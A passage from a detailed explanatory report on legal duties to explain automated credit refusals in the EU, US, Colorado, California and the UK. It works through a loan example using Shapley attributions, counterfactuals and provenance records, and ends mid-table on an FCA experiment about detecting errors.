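| Article 86 | Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |

The amending regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the general start date has not changed. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, from the law firm Steptoe, also says that obligations outside the targeted amendments keep their dates. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August.

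The right to an explanation in Article 86 may not apply to anything yet, because it depends on there being a "high-risk AI system", and the article that defines which systems are high-risk does not apply until December 2027. One could reply that Annex III names credit scoring clearly enough without that definition, and that the legislators could easily have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

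The amended Article 111(2) is a second obstacle, and it is harder to avoid. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use when the postponed rules start, "this Regulation" applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly from that date onward. Every high-risk system in use today falls into this group. Read literally, the exemption covers Article 86 too, so a bank using a credit model today would owe no explanation under the AI Act.

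The recitals on EUR-Lex suggest a narrower purpose. They justify the delay by the lack of technical standards and national authorities, and describe the exemption mainly as relief for providers. A bank can tell a customer what its software did without a technical standard. But a recital can't easily override an article's wording, which here favours the bank. For now, a refused applicant would be wise to use the GDPR wherever it applies rather than rely on Article 86 alone.

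The exemption could also last well beyond 2027. A lender that keeps an old system would remain outside the Act until the system's design changed significantly, and it isn't obvious whether retraining a credit model on newer data counts as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but there is none for systems used by private lenders and employers.

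Enforcement will need authorities, and FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that several member states had yet to appoint some of theirs.

### Logs under the AI Act

Article 12 will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. Explaining a decision to the person affected is not among these purposes. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act lists the minimum that logs must contain, including the time of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for credit scoring.

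Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Banks must keep the logs with the records that financial regulation already requires. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. People who don't know that a system was involved are unlikely to use Article 86 to ask about its role.

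The Act does not specify a format for the logs. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. A detailed standard could make logs from different suppliers easier to combine.

A log that met Article 12 could still omit the loan applicant's mistaken match, because the matching software may not be part of the AI system. The retention period could also be too short. If the applicant discovered the false late payment eight months later, when another lender refused them, the first lender might already have lawfully deleted the log.

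## What do US and UK rules require?

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), an anti-discrimination law that Congress expanded in 1976. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, which gives an applicant's "already over-extended financial situation" as an example of a useful reason. The Senate committee behind the change also expected reasons to help applicants correct wrong information that a lender had relied on, as in the loan example.

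### The adverse action notice

Regulation B, which implements ECOA, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either lists specific reasons or tells the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes the rule and an official commentary. Under its *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender must give the "principal reason(s)" and can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

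According to the commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. In the loan example, two lines in the style of the CFPB's sample form would probably be enough:

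> Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others
>
> Excessive obligations in relation to income

This is much less than the applicant would probably get in the EU. It includes neither the score nor the limit, and it doesn't mention that a loan officer would have reviewed the application if not for the late payment. It counts as accurate even though the late payment is somebody else's, because the lender's formula did score it.

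The commentary also covers parts of the decision pipeline outside the model. If a single factor such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that factor. If a score falls in a "gray band" and an officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment. The record of application 48 leaves out the officer's reason, so the lender could not write the required notice from that record alone.

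### A legal choice of reference data

A model may use dozens of factors, so the lender needs a way to pick the principal ones. The commentary describes two methods, both of which report the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below a group's average. The group is either all applicants or only those whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score.

The methods assume that each factor has a score of its own, which the 10DL term in the lender's formula prevents. The alternative formula from the section on trust has no such term and refuses the same people:

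risk = 10 + 22D + 20L + 2T

Suppose that 40% of all applicants have a high debt ratio, 20% have a late payment and 50% have a short credit history. The average applicant then gets 22 × 0.4 = 8.8 points for debt, and the loan applicant gets 22, a gap of 13.2. (High numbers are bad here, so the lender looks for the factors where the applicant is furthest above the average.)

| Comparison group | Debt ratio | Late payment | Short history |
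|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 13.2 | 16 | 1 |
| Applicants who were only just approved (risk 12) | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Applicants who only just avoided automatic refusal (risk 34) | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The main reason is the late payment in the first row and the debt ratio in the second. The third row depends on what "passing" means for a lender with two limits, which the commentary doesn't address. The people in that row have a high debt ratio and a short history but no late payment, so debt is no longer among the reasons. Approval is the more natural reading of "passing", but a lender could argue for the other one.

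For a weighted sum like this formula, each gap is also the factor's Shapley value with that group as the reference data. Regulation B therefore partly settles which reference data to use, a choice that no theorem can settle. Comparing the applicant with someone who also had a late payment would hide the late payment, but neither of the commentary's methods hides it here. A lender would find such a comparison hard to defend, because the commentary also forbids leaving out a principal reason.

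But the rule gives lenders a lot of discretion. The commentary allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either method, although those two methods can give different results. It also doesn't explain how to score separate factors in a model that combines them, such as a neural network. A lender with such a model has to choose an attribution method first, and that choice can also change the reasons.

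### Mistakes in the credit file

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), bases its notice requirements on where the lender's information came from. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* lists three triggers for a notice: information from a credit agency's report, from another outside source, or from a company in the same corporate group. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that a borrower refused over their rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained it. The lender must name the agency if the history was in an agency's report, but if it came directly from a landlord, the borrower generally has to ask the lender what kind of information it used. A lender therefore has to record the source of its data to know which notice to send.

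If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the credit score rather than the lender's decision. Under the commentary on Regulation B, disclosing them doesn't replace the specific reasons that ECOA requires. An applicant can therefore receive two lists of reasons from two different models in the same letter. In the loan example, the agency supplied a late payment rather than a score, so the lender would have no key factors to disclose.

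The FCRA's route for correcting an error has several steps:

1. The lender's notice gives the agency's contact details and tells the applicant that they can dispute the data. It also offers a free copy of the report if they ask within 60 days.
2. The applicant reads the report, finds a late payment they don't recognise, and disputes it.
3. The agency contacts whoever supplied the entry and investigates, usually within 30 days. It must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it can't verify.
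4. If the applicant asks, the agency sends the correction to lenders that received the report in the past six months.

The lender doesn't have to reconsider the refusal, so the applicant may need to apply again.

This route works if the agency made the mistaken match. If the lender's software attached the entry to the wrong person, the agency's report on the applicant will be correct, and disputing it will achieve nothing. The applicant could still see that the lender's notice mentions late payments and the report contains none. That contradiction is good evidence that the lender made an error, but the applicant would have to compare the two documents and persuade the lender to investigate.

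### Lenders that had not checked their reasons

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes examinations of car lenders that used machine-learning models, some with more than a thousand input variables. Examiners found that the lenders had not validated that their processes for selecting reasons produced accurate results, and told them to test those processes. The lenders updated their policies and submitted reports on their validation work, which the CFPB was still reviewing.

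The CFPB refers to institutions in the plural to protect their anonymity, even when a finding concerns only one, so the report doesn't show how common the problem was. The CFPB accepted that lenders might use explanation methods such as feature attribution, provided that they could validate them, but the report doesn't describe what a successful validation would look like. Validation is demanding for a complex model, but a lender could at least test the reported reasons by changing each factor to its average value and checking that the score improves more than it does for the factors left out. This would catch gross errors, though it could miss factors that matter only in combination.

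### What the CFPB withdrew

The CFPB had set out its position on complex models in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it told lenders that they could not excuse a missing or vague explanation by arguing that their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand", as ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. In Circular 2023-03, it warned that ticking a reason on the sample forms' checklist was not enough if that reason did not specifically and accurately describe why the lender had refused.

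On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew both circulars on algorithms. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* also lists a 2021 opinion on matching records to people by name only and a 2022 circular on how to investigate disputed entries. Those two were more relevant to the loan applicant's problem than the circulars on algorithms.

The CFPB withdrew 67 documents that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025). The bureau gave general reasons, including a new policy of issuing guidance only to reduce burdens on business, and did not criticise the interpretations themselves. NCLC writes for lawyers who represent consumers, so it has an interest in presenting the withdrawal as unimportant, but it is right that the circulars only interpreted the law. ECOA, Regulation B and the official commentary still bind lenders. The commentary already requires reasons that accurately describe the factors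 a lender scored, so the principle behind both circulars still applies.

Enforcement has probably changed more than the law. NCLC reports that the CFPB is cutting back its own enforcement and largely leaving it to others. Applicants can sue lenders under ECOA, but someone who receives two plausible reasons has little way of knowing whether the reasons came from a badly tested method.

### Regulation B in 2026

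In April 2026, the CFPB published amendments to Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July. The most important one removes liability for disparate impact, where a practice harms a protected group without intent to discriminate. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The other main changes are to the rules on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and on discouraging people from applying.

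None of this changes the duty to give reasons, but it weakens other parts of the January 2025 report, in which examiners told lenders to look for equally accurate models with smaller racial disparities. The report's order to validate reasons rests on the notice rules, which remain in force.

Fair housing groups and two companies that test lending models for bias have challenged the amendments in court. They did not ask the judge to suspend the amendments, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), and written arguments continue until 12 January 2027. Lenders must follow the amended rule unless a court sets it aside.

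### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned at the time, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. In November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

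The law covers automated technology that materially influences decisions about credit, jobs, education, housing, insurance, health care or public services. A person can make the final decision and the law still applies, provided that the system's output was more than a trivial factor. Under Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an organisation that uses such a system must do the following after an adverse outcome:

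| When | What the person gets |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | A plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it |
| Within 30 days | A simple way to ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data used |
| On request | Instructions for seeing and correcting wrong data |
| On request | Review by a human, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

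Most of this information would come from a provenance record. The law doesn't expressly entitle the person to the main factors behind the output, but it requires the human reviewer to have access to them. The reviewer must also consider the original evidence, have the authority to override the decision, and not simply defer to the system. In the loan example, the evidence would include the late-payment entry and the application form, so a careful reviewer could spot that the names differ.

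The right to correct data is also useful because it covers the data the lender used as well as the agency's file. It doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores, so the applicant could ask the lender to remove the late payment but not to change the score of 57 directly.

A lender's federal notice also satisfies Colorado's disclosure rules, but only if it contains everything Colorado requires. The two-line notice above does not, so the lender would have to add what its software did and how the applicant can get the other information, which might take one more paragraph.

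Lenders must keep their compliance records for at least three years, and these may include the system's version and a log of changes. Someone who discovered a false late payment eight months after a refusal would therefore have a good chance of finding out which version scored them. But "sources" could mean just the name of the credit agency, and the law doesn't clearly require a lender to record how its software matched an entry to a person.

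Trade secrets get more protection than in the EU, where an authority or court decides whether an organisation can withhold one. Under this law, the organisation decides for itself but must tell the person that it has withheld one. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a refused applicant can't sue under it.

Colorado has now adopted detailed rules, which also cover loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company may decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Enforcement may be lenient at first. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, reports that the attorney general's office planned to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw was writing for the US Chamber of Commerce,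 a business lobby, which wanted at least another twelve months.

### California

California's privacy regulator completed its own rules in September 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for those decisions.

These rules require more explanation of the model than Colorado's do. A person can ask for enough detail about the system's logic to understand how it turned their data into an output, and can ask how the business used that output. The business must also notify people about the technology before using it. It must let them opt out unless an exception applies, such as when it offers an appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision.

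The rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. They don't cover a decision by a loan officer who understands the score, reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to decide. Colorado's law would still cover that decision if the score influenced the officer.

California's privacy law also exempts much of the data that lenders use, including data that the FCRA or federal financial privacy law already governs. The loan applicant would probably gain little from California's rules. A job applicant rejected by software could gain more, because no federal law gives every rejected job applicant a right to the reasons. Colorado's law covers some of the data that California exempts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026).

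### The UK's new safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so the rules still apply when an officer approves every output without looking at it.

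The new articles drop the general prohibition on significant automated decisions. They keep a strict limit for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, but otherwise allow these decisions if the organisation has a lawful basis and provides four safeguards. The organisation must give people information about the decisions it has taken about them and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The lender in the loan example can therefore automate refusals more easily than before, but it must still let the applicant challenge a refusal.

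The first safeguard requires "information about" a decision but doesn't mention reasons. A lender would have a weak argument that telling an applicant that software refused the application is enough, because that reading would undermine the right to contest the decision. Article 15 of the UK GDPR still gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The right to an explanation is less settled in the UK than in the EU, because UK judges may take the EU court's 2025 Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account but aren't bound by it.

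Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025), in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, argue that Parliament should give credit applicants an explicit right to explanation, and report evidence that the public wants this. The Act, which became law after they published, does not contain that right. The government can add to the safeguards by regulation, which would be the quickest way to require reasons.

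An older law helps with mistakes in credit files. For most kinds of consumer credit, the Consumer Credit Act 1974 requires a lender that refuses an application because of information from a credit reference agency to tell the applicant so and name the agency. The applicant can then ask the agency to correct the entry. If the agency refuses, the applicant can add a note of up to 200 words to the file. As in the US, this is less useful if the lender made the match.

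### The ICO's guidance

The most detailed UK advice on what to tell people is *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which the ICO published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. It describes six kinds of explanation, each with a process-based version (about governance) and an outcome-based version (about the particular decision). The table applies them to the loan example.

| Kind | Process-based | Outcome-based |
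|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How the lender made sure it could explain the model | Why this applicant scored 57 and was refused |
| Responsibility | Who is in charge of each stage | Whom to ask for a review |
| Data | What data the lender used to build the model | Which data it used about this applicant, and from where |
| Fairness | How the lender tests for bias | Whether similar applicants got similar treatment |
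| Safety and performance | How the lender tests accuracy and reliability | How reliable the system is for a case like this |
| Impact | How the lender assessed the effects on people | What the refusal means for this applicant |

A lender could complete the middle column before anyone applied, and none of it would reveal the false late payment. The outcome-based rationale explanation would show that a late payment raised the score, and the outcome-based data explanation would show where the entry came from. The guidance recommends choosing which kinds of explanation to put first based on the setting, the effect on the person and the audience. For a refused loan, these two outcome-based explanations and the contact for a review seem most useful.

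The ICO's 2020 guidance isn't a statutory code, so ignoring it doesn't break the law by itself. In June 2025 the ICO announced plans for a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, then placed the guidance under review when the Data (Use and Access) Act became law later that month. The guidance still describes the old Article 22, so a lender using it in 2026 has to check the guidance's legal advice against Articles 22A to 22D. The Act doesn't affect the practical advice on what a useful explanation contains.

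## Which kind of explanation suits which question and duty?

To meet these duties, a lender must decide what to compute from its model and what to record about everything else. The table compares which questions each kind of explanation can answer and what the lender must have kept before someone asks.

| Question | Model explanation | Needed beforehand | Provenance-based explanation | Needed beforehand |
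|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered? | Yes, compared with chosen reference data | The inputs, a model that still runs, the reference data | No, only which inputs the model received | A log of the inputs |
| What would change the result? | Yes, for changes to the inputs | The inputs, the model, the thresholds and other rules | No, unless someone stored the answer | A stored counterfactual |
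| Where did the data come from? | No | – | Yes | Logged sources and matching steps |
| Did a human decide? | No | – | Partly: who took part, but not how carefully | The person's identity, the time, the reasons |
| Who is responsible? | No | – | Partly: who carried out each step | Names or roles for each step, including suppliers |
| Which model version ran? | No | – | Yes | A version number logged with the decision |

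A model explanation needs the version number in the last row, while a provenance record stays readable after the lender has deleted the model. A lender that kept its inputs and model can add an attribution method years later, but it can't retroactively log a step that it didn't record.

Not everyone needs both kinds of explanation. A school authority that ranks children by fixed rules can explain a refusal from its record of how it applied the rules, and a data scientist looking for bugs may only need attributions. A refused loan applicant, however, could reasonably ask every question in the table.

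### Four faults in the loan example

Planting faults in the loan example shows what the table means in practice, and the example already contains one, a late payment matched to the wrong person. An attribution that compares the applicant with someone with a clean file gives the late payment 20 points, and an applicant who has never missed a payment would know that something was wrong. The lender wouldn't, because L = 1 looks the same whoever missed the payment. The applicant would get no hint either if the reference person also had a late payment, or if the lender sent only the counterfactual about debts. Anyone could find the mistake by comparing the names in the provenance record, provided the record includes the matching step rather than starting at L = 1.

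Now suppose that the late payment is genuine but the limit is wrong. The lender's credit committee approved automatic refusal above 60, and an employee typed 50. Since the formula never gives more than 57, the committee's limit would have sent every risky application to a loan officer. The attributions of 17, 20 and 5 are correct under either limit, so they don't reveal the mistake. A counterfactual depends on the limit but is computed with 50, so it doesn't reveal the mistake either. The record does if it includes both the limit the software applied and the committee's minutes. If the committee itself had chosen 50 unwisely, the record would show only who chose it. To learn that 50 was a poor choice, the lender would need data on whether people with scores near 50 repaid their loans.

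An unreasonable weight is easier to find with an attribution than with a counterfactual. Suppose a short credit history should add 5 points but adds 20. The applicant's score is then 72, with Shapley values of 17 for the debt ratio, 20 for the late payment and 20 for the short history. Anyone who knows lending would question a model that treats a short history as seriously as a missed payment. But the counterfactual sentences about avoiding a refusal stay the same. The score is 47 without the late payment and 50 with a normal debt ratio, so either change still leads to a review. With a longer history it is 52, which is still a refusal. Only the counterfactual for automatic approval changes, because it now also requires a longer history.

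The provenance record of the refusal also looks normal. The record would help if an employee had typed the 20 and it included that edit, but there is no such edit to record when a model learns a weight from data.

If the badly weighted input is a sensitive one, such as gender, one person's attributions may not be enough. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that the attribution for gender can differ from one applicant to the next, so somebody has to combine the values for many applicants to see a pattern.

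In the last fault, a different applicant scores 35 and goes to a loan officer. The system recommends refusal, and the officer confirms every recommendation without reading the file. A model explanation would not reveal this, because it would be the same if the officer had spent an hour on the case. A provenance-based explanation could mislead the applicant, because the loan demonstrator's template would say that a credit officer had reviewed the recommendation. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to determine whether a person's involvement was meaningful. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly argues that, under the AI Act, a bare log may satisfy part of the duty to record events without being evidence of effective human oversight.

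The lender can detect this officer by looking at many records together. If the officer confirmed all 400 of 400 cases, typically in four seconds, it would be hard to call that a review. An officer who waits before clicking would pass this check, so the lender could also mix in test applications with obvious errors, such as a payment under another person's name, and see whether anyone notices.

### Which duty needs which explanation

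The principal reasons in a US adverse action notice come mostly from the model, but the lender also needs a record of where its data came from and any officer's reasons. Colorado's law depends mainly on records. In the EU, explaining the procedure actually applied to someone's data requires both a model explanation and a record, while the right to a copy of the data and to know its source requires a record. An answer under Article 86 of the AI Act would come largely from a record of the system's role and the officer's reasons, supported by a model explanation. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out that the Act doesn't yet oblige anyone to keep that record.

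According to Bauer and colleagues, the Regional Court of Bayreuth in Germany ordered a credit bureau in 2025 to give a very specific model explanation, disclosing how it had weighted each item of data and what the score would have been without that item. In the loan example, the score would be 32 without the late payment, 35 without the high debt ratio and 52 without the short history, which are drops of 25, 22 and 5 points. The drops add up to 52 points, although the applicant scores only 42 points above someone with a clean file, because the 10 points that the debt ratio and the late payment share are counted in both drops.

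The order suits an applicant who wants to know how much one wrong entry hurt their application. A provenance record can't show this, and a Shapley value measures it only when there are no joint effects. The lender still has to decide what "without" means for an input like income, which can't simply be absent.

### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to rank explanation methods by how well they fit the law. They selected ten methods that each appeared in at least ten of 30 survey articles, which together covered more than 100 methods. They then rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether its explanations stay similar for similar cases. ChatGPT suggested ratings first, and the researchers changed all of them.

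A legal expert on the team decided which properties each article of the Act requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. The final score averages a method's results for faithfulness, robustness and complexity. For Article 86, complexity means how few inputs the explanation mentions. The table includes the leading methods for Article 86 and, for comparison, LIME.

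| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (if-then rules guided by SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM (smallest sufficient or necessary facts) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (several different counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

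The paper's own top three are SHAP, Anchors and RuleSHAP, but its ratings and formula give CEM and DiCE the same score as RuleSHAP. SHAP also came first for the instructions that providers must give deployers (0.84) and for technical documentation (0.76).

The researchers tested the ranking by changing the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the order of the methods did not change. They did not vary the ratings, which are more subjective. SHAP got 4 out of 5 for stability, while Anchors, CEM and DiCE each got 1 because they rely on random searches. A 4 is fair for exact Shapley values, but Kernel SHAP also relies on random samples. If SHAP got a 1 for stability, it would score 0.67 and fall just behind Anchors.

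Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance. The scores also leave out the parts of an Article 86 answer that no attribution covers, such as the officer's reasons. The ranking may help a lender choose a method for the part of its answer about the model, but it can't show whether the whole answer is good enough.

### What legal experts made of model explanations

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which specialists in data protection law judged explanations of a refused loan. The researchers contacted about thirty specialists, received nine usable questionnaires and interviewed six people for about half an hour each. Participants took the role of in-house legal adviser at a bank whose model, a large collection of decision trees, had rated a customer as high-risk.

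Everyone saw a SHAP chart for the whole model and two of three explanations for the individual customer. The three were a SHAP chart, two counterfactuals from DiCE, and a pair of rules from the LORE method, one for the refusal and one for a different result.

The researchers could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts found the chart of the whole model the least useful because it contained nothing about the customer. They disagreed about the clarity of the individual SHAP charts, and most thought the charts would not help anyone check whether the decision was lawful and fair. A small majority thought the DiCE counterfactuals would help a customer contest the decision. One expert liked that customers could check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. The data appeared beside the counterfactuals, so a plain copy of it might have been just as useful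 for this check.

Several experts wanted plain-language text rather than charts alone, and some asked for a justification of the decision. One remarked that most of these explanations don't contain the arguments a person would want to make. State and colleagues recommend combining local and global explanations, adding the reasons behind the decision, and letting readers open further layers of detail.

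The study asked nine lawyers about an invented case, so it can't settle what the law requires. The researchers designed it while the AI Act was still a draft, well before the EU's Court of Justice suggested that a counterfactual could be sufficient in a case like CK's. Some experts had doubted that counterfactuals were suitable for contesting a decision at all, but that doubt matters less after the judgment. The experts saw no provenance-based explanations. State and colleagues mention the loan demonstrator and note that it covers things their own explanations do not, such as how the lender collected the data. A study that showed lawyers both kinds of explanation would be more useful to a lender deciding what to build.

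### Storing the attribution or computing it later

Huynh and colleagues suggested including attributions in the provenance record. In PROV terms, the attribution is an entity and its calculation is an activity that used the model, the inputs and the reference data. For the loan example, the record could contain the following.

```
decision         automatic refusal (refuse above 50,
                 approve at 20 or below)
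model version    3.2
inputs           D = 1, L = 1, T = 1
score            57
method           exact Shapley values, software release 1.4
reference data   one case: D = L = T = 0, score 15
attribution      D 17, L 20, T 5
```

If the method draws a random sample, the record also needs the sample or the random seed.

The record has to make clear which output the attribution explains. The model recommended approving application 48, and the officer refused it. An attribution would explain the model's recommendation, and it would mislead a customer who read it as the reason for the refusal. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, recommend a chain of records with separate entries for the recommendation, the decision and the action that follows.

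A lender could compute an attribution only when an applicant asks for one, instead of storing it. This saves work, but it is risky if the model has changed. For example, if the lender has since adopted the alternative formula from the section on trust, the main reason given to the applicant would change from the late payment to the debt ratio. *Delta-Audit* (2025) measures how attributions change from one version of a model to the next. It uses the same data preparation and fixed random seeds for both versions, so any difference comes from the models.

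Keeping the old model may not be enough to reproduce the same numbers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), which covers language models, recommends recording exact versions, settings and the software and hardware environment, but warns that even this does not guarantee an identical rerun. A credit model made of decision trees is much easier to rerun if the lender also keeps the code that prepares the data.

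Computing an attribution for every applicant is fast for tree models but slow for some others, so a lender with a slow method could compute attributions only for refusals.

It is better to store the reasons the lender sends to the applicant. Storing ties them to the model that made the decision, and the lender has to choose its method and reference data before anyone complains. Recomputing is better for questions nobody anticipated, such as whether a smaller loan would have been approved. A lender that keeps both the attribution and the model can also check one against the other. If they don't match, the lender knows it has the wrong version or a damaged record.

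Explaining decisions from recorded provenance takes more work at the start, because somebody has to change the lender's systems to record it. Later explanations take less. In the credit card scenario, Huynh and colleagues needed only 11 queries for 22 sentence plans, since several sentences could use the results of the same query.

### Secrets and personal data

Model explanations can reveal enough to reconstruct the model. The legal experts' study names this reverse engineering as a technical risk, and the loan example shows how it could happen. The kind of answer the Bayreuth court ordered would contain the scores 57, 32, 35 and 52. Someone who knows the general form of the formula would then have only one number left to find, and could work it out by learning that a clean file scores 15. Reconstructing a model with hundreds of inputs would take far more answers. The lender could reveal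 less by listing the reasons in order without points, but the applicant would then learn less too.

A company that claims a trade secret in the EU has to show the information to an authority or court. How well this protects the secret depends on the country, according to Bauer and colleagues. In Austria, the data protection authority can examine the material privately. In Germany, applicants have to go to a civil court, where confidentiality orders do not stop the opposing party from seeing the material. Bauer and colleagues also report that the credit agency SCHUFA relies on two established types of model, offers consumers simplified explanations in an app and gives full details only to data protection authorities.

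Bauer and colleagues propose a trusted intermediary that would hold companies' models and training data and write the explanations itself. This would protect the models and stop lenders from picking a convenient explanation method. But the intermediary would also need the provenance record. With only the model and the training data, it could accurately report that a late payment had raised the applicant's score, but it could not find out whose payment it was.

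Reference data raise a privacy problem because they often come from past customers. Under the GDPR, a lender that collected those customers' data to train a model may have to show that using the data to explain decisions is compatible with that purpose. Bauer and colleagues note that neither the Bayreuth court nor the Court of Justice discussed this conflict, although both expect companies to give explanations that may depend on such data. An invented reference applicant, like the one with a clean file, avoids the problem. Group averages also avoid it if the model is a weighted sum, but explaining a model with joint effects generally requires more than averages.

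Records must also satisfy competing demands. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns the Act's record-keeping rules into a list of checks, including whether version control makes past states of the system reproducible and whether the organisation keeps only the records it needs, as the GDPR requires. A lender could pass both checks by keeping old models for years and deleting applicants' data once the time for complaints has passed.

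### A combined reply

The lender's reply to the loan applicant needs some care because the late payment is another customer's personal data. The lender doesn't know that yet, but its record shows that the software matched the entry by name alone. The lender can therefore leave out the creditor and the amount until it has checked the applicant's identity against the entry.

| Sentence in the reply | Where it comes from |
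|---|---|
| Our software refused your application, and no member of staff reviewed it. | Provenance record |
| It estimated a 57% risk that you would not repay, and it refuses applications above 50%. | Provenance record, which includes the score and the limit |
| Compared with someone who has none of the problems we check for, you had 20 extra points for a late payment, 17 for high debts and 5 for a short credit history. | Model explanation, stored when the software made the decision |
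| Without the late payment, or with a normal level of debt for your income, a loan officer would have reviewed your application. | Model explanation, computed on request with model version 3.2 |
| The late payment came from a credit agency, and our software matched it to you by name only. | Provenance record |
| If you do not recognise it, please tell us, and an officer will check the entry and review your application. | Standard text, the same in every letter about a late payment |

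## Do explanations help people find and contest errors?

The combined reply ends by asking the loan applicant whether they recognise the late payment. This question helps only if the applicant notices the entry, realises it is wrong and contacts the lender. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, has published an experiment on how well people notice such errors. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults through Prolific, an online panel that pays study participants.

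### The FCA's experiment

Participants imagined they had applied for a credit card. They read a profile of their finances, which they had to assume was true. They then read a message from the lender with its decision and an explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it or answer that they didn't know. Everyone judged five decisions and earned money for each correct answer. The researchers warned them that the lender's algorithm could make mistakes.

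One approval and one refusal were correct. The researchers classed the other three decisions, all refusals, as wrong. One had wrong data and two had flawed logic:

- Wrong data: the lender counted a debt collection account that did not appear in the profile.
- One factor outweighed everything: the applicant earned £180,000 a year and was using 11% of their credit limit, but the algorithm refused them over a single debt collection account.
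- A relevant factor ignored: the algorithm took no account of an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations. The data list showed all six items available to the algorithm, used or not, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. The factor list showed only the items the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt the application. The third explanation added sources and averages to the factor list. The fourth also gave the exact rule, such as refusing anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts.

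In the table, the data list column shows percentages of correct judgements or of participants. The other columns show differences from that column in percentage points.

| | Data list | Factor list | Factors, sources and averages | The same plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the five decisions judged correctly | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| One factor outweighed everything | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
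| Relevant factor ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
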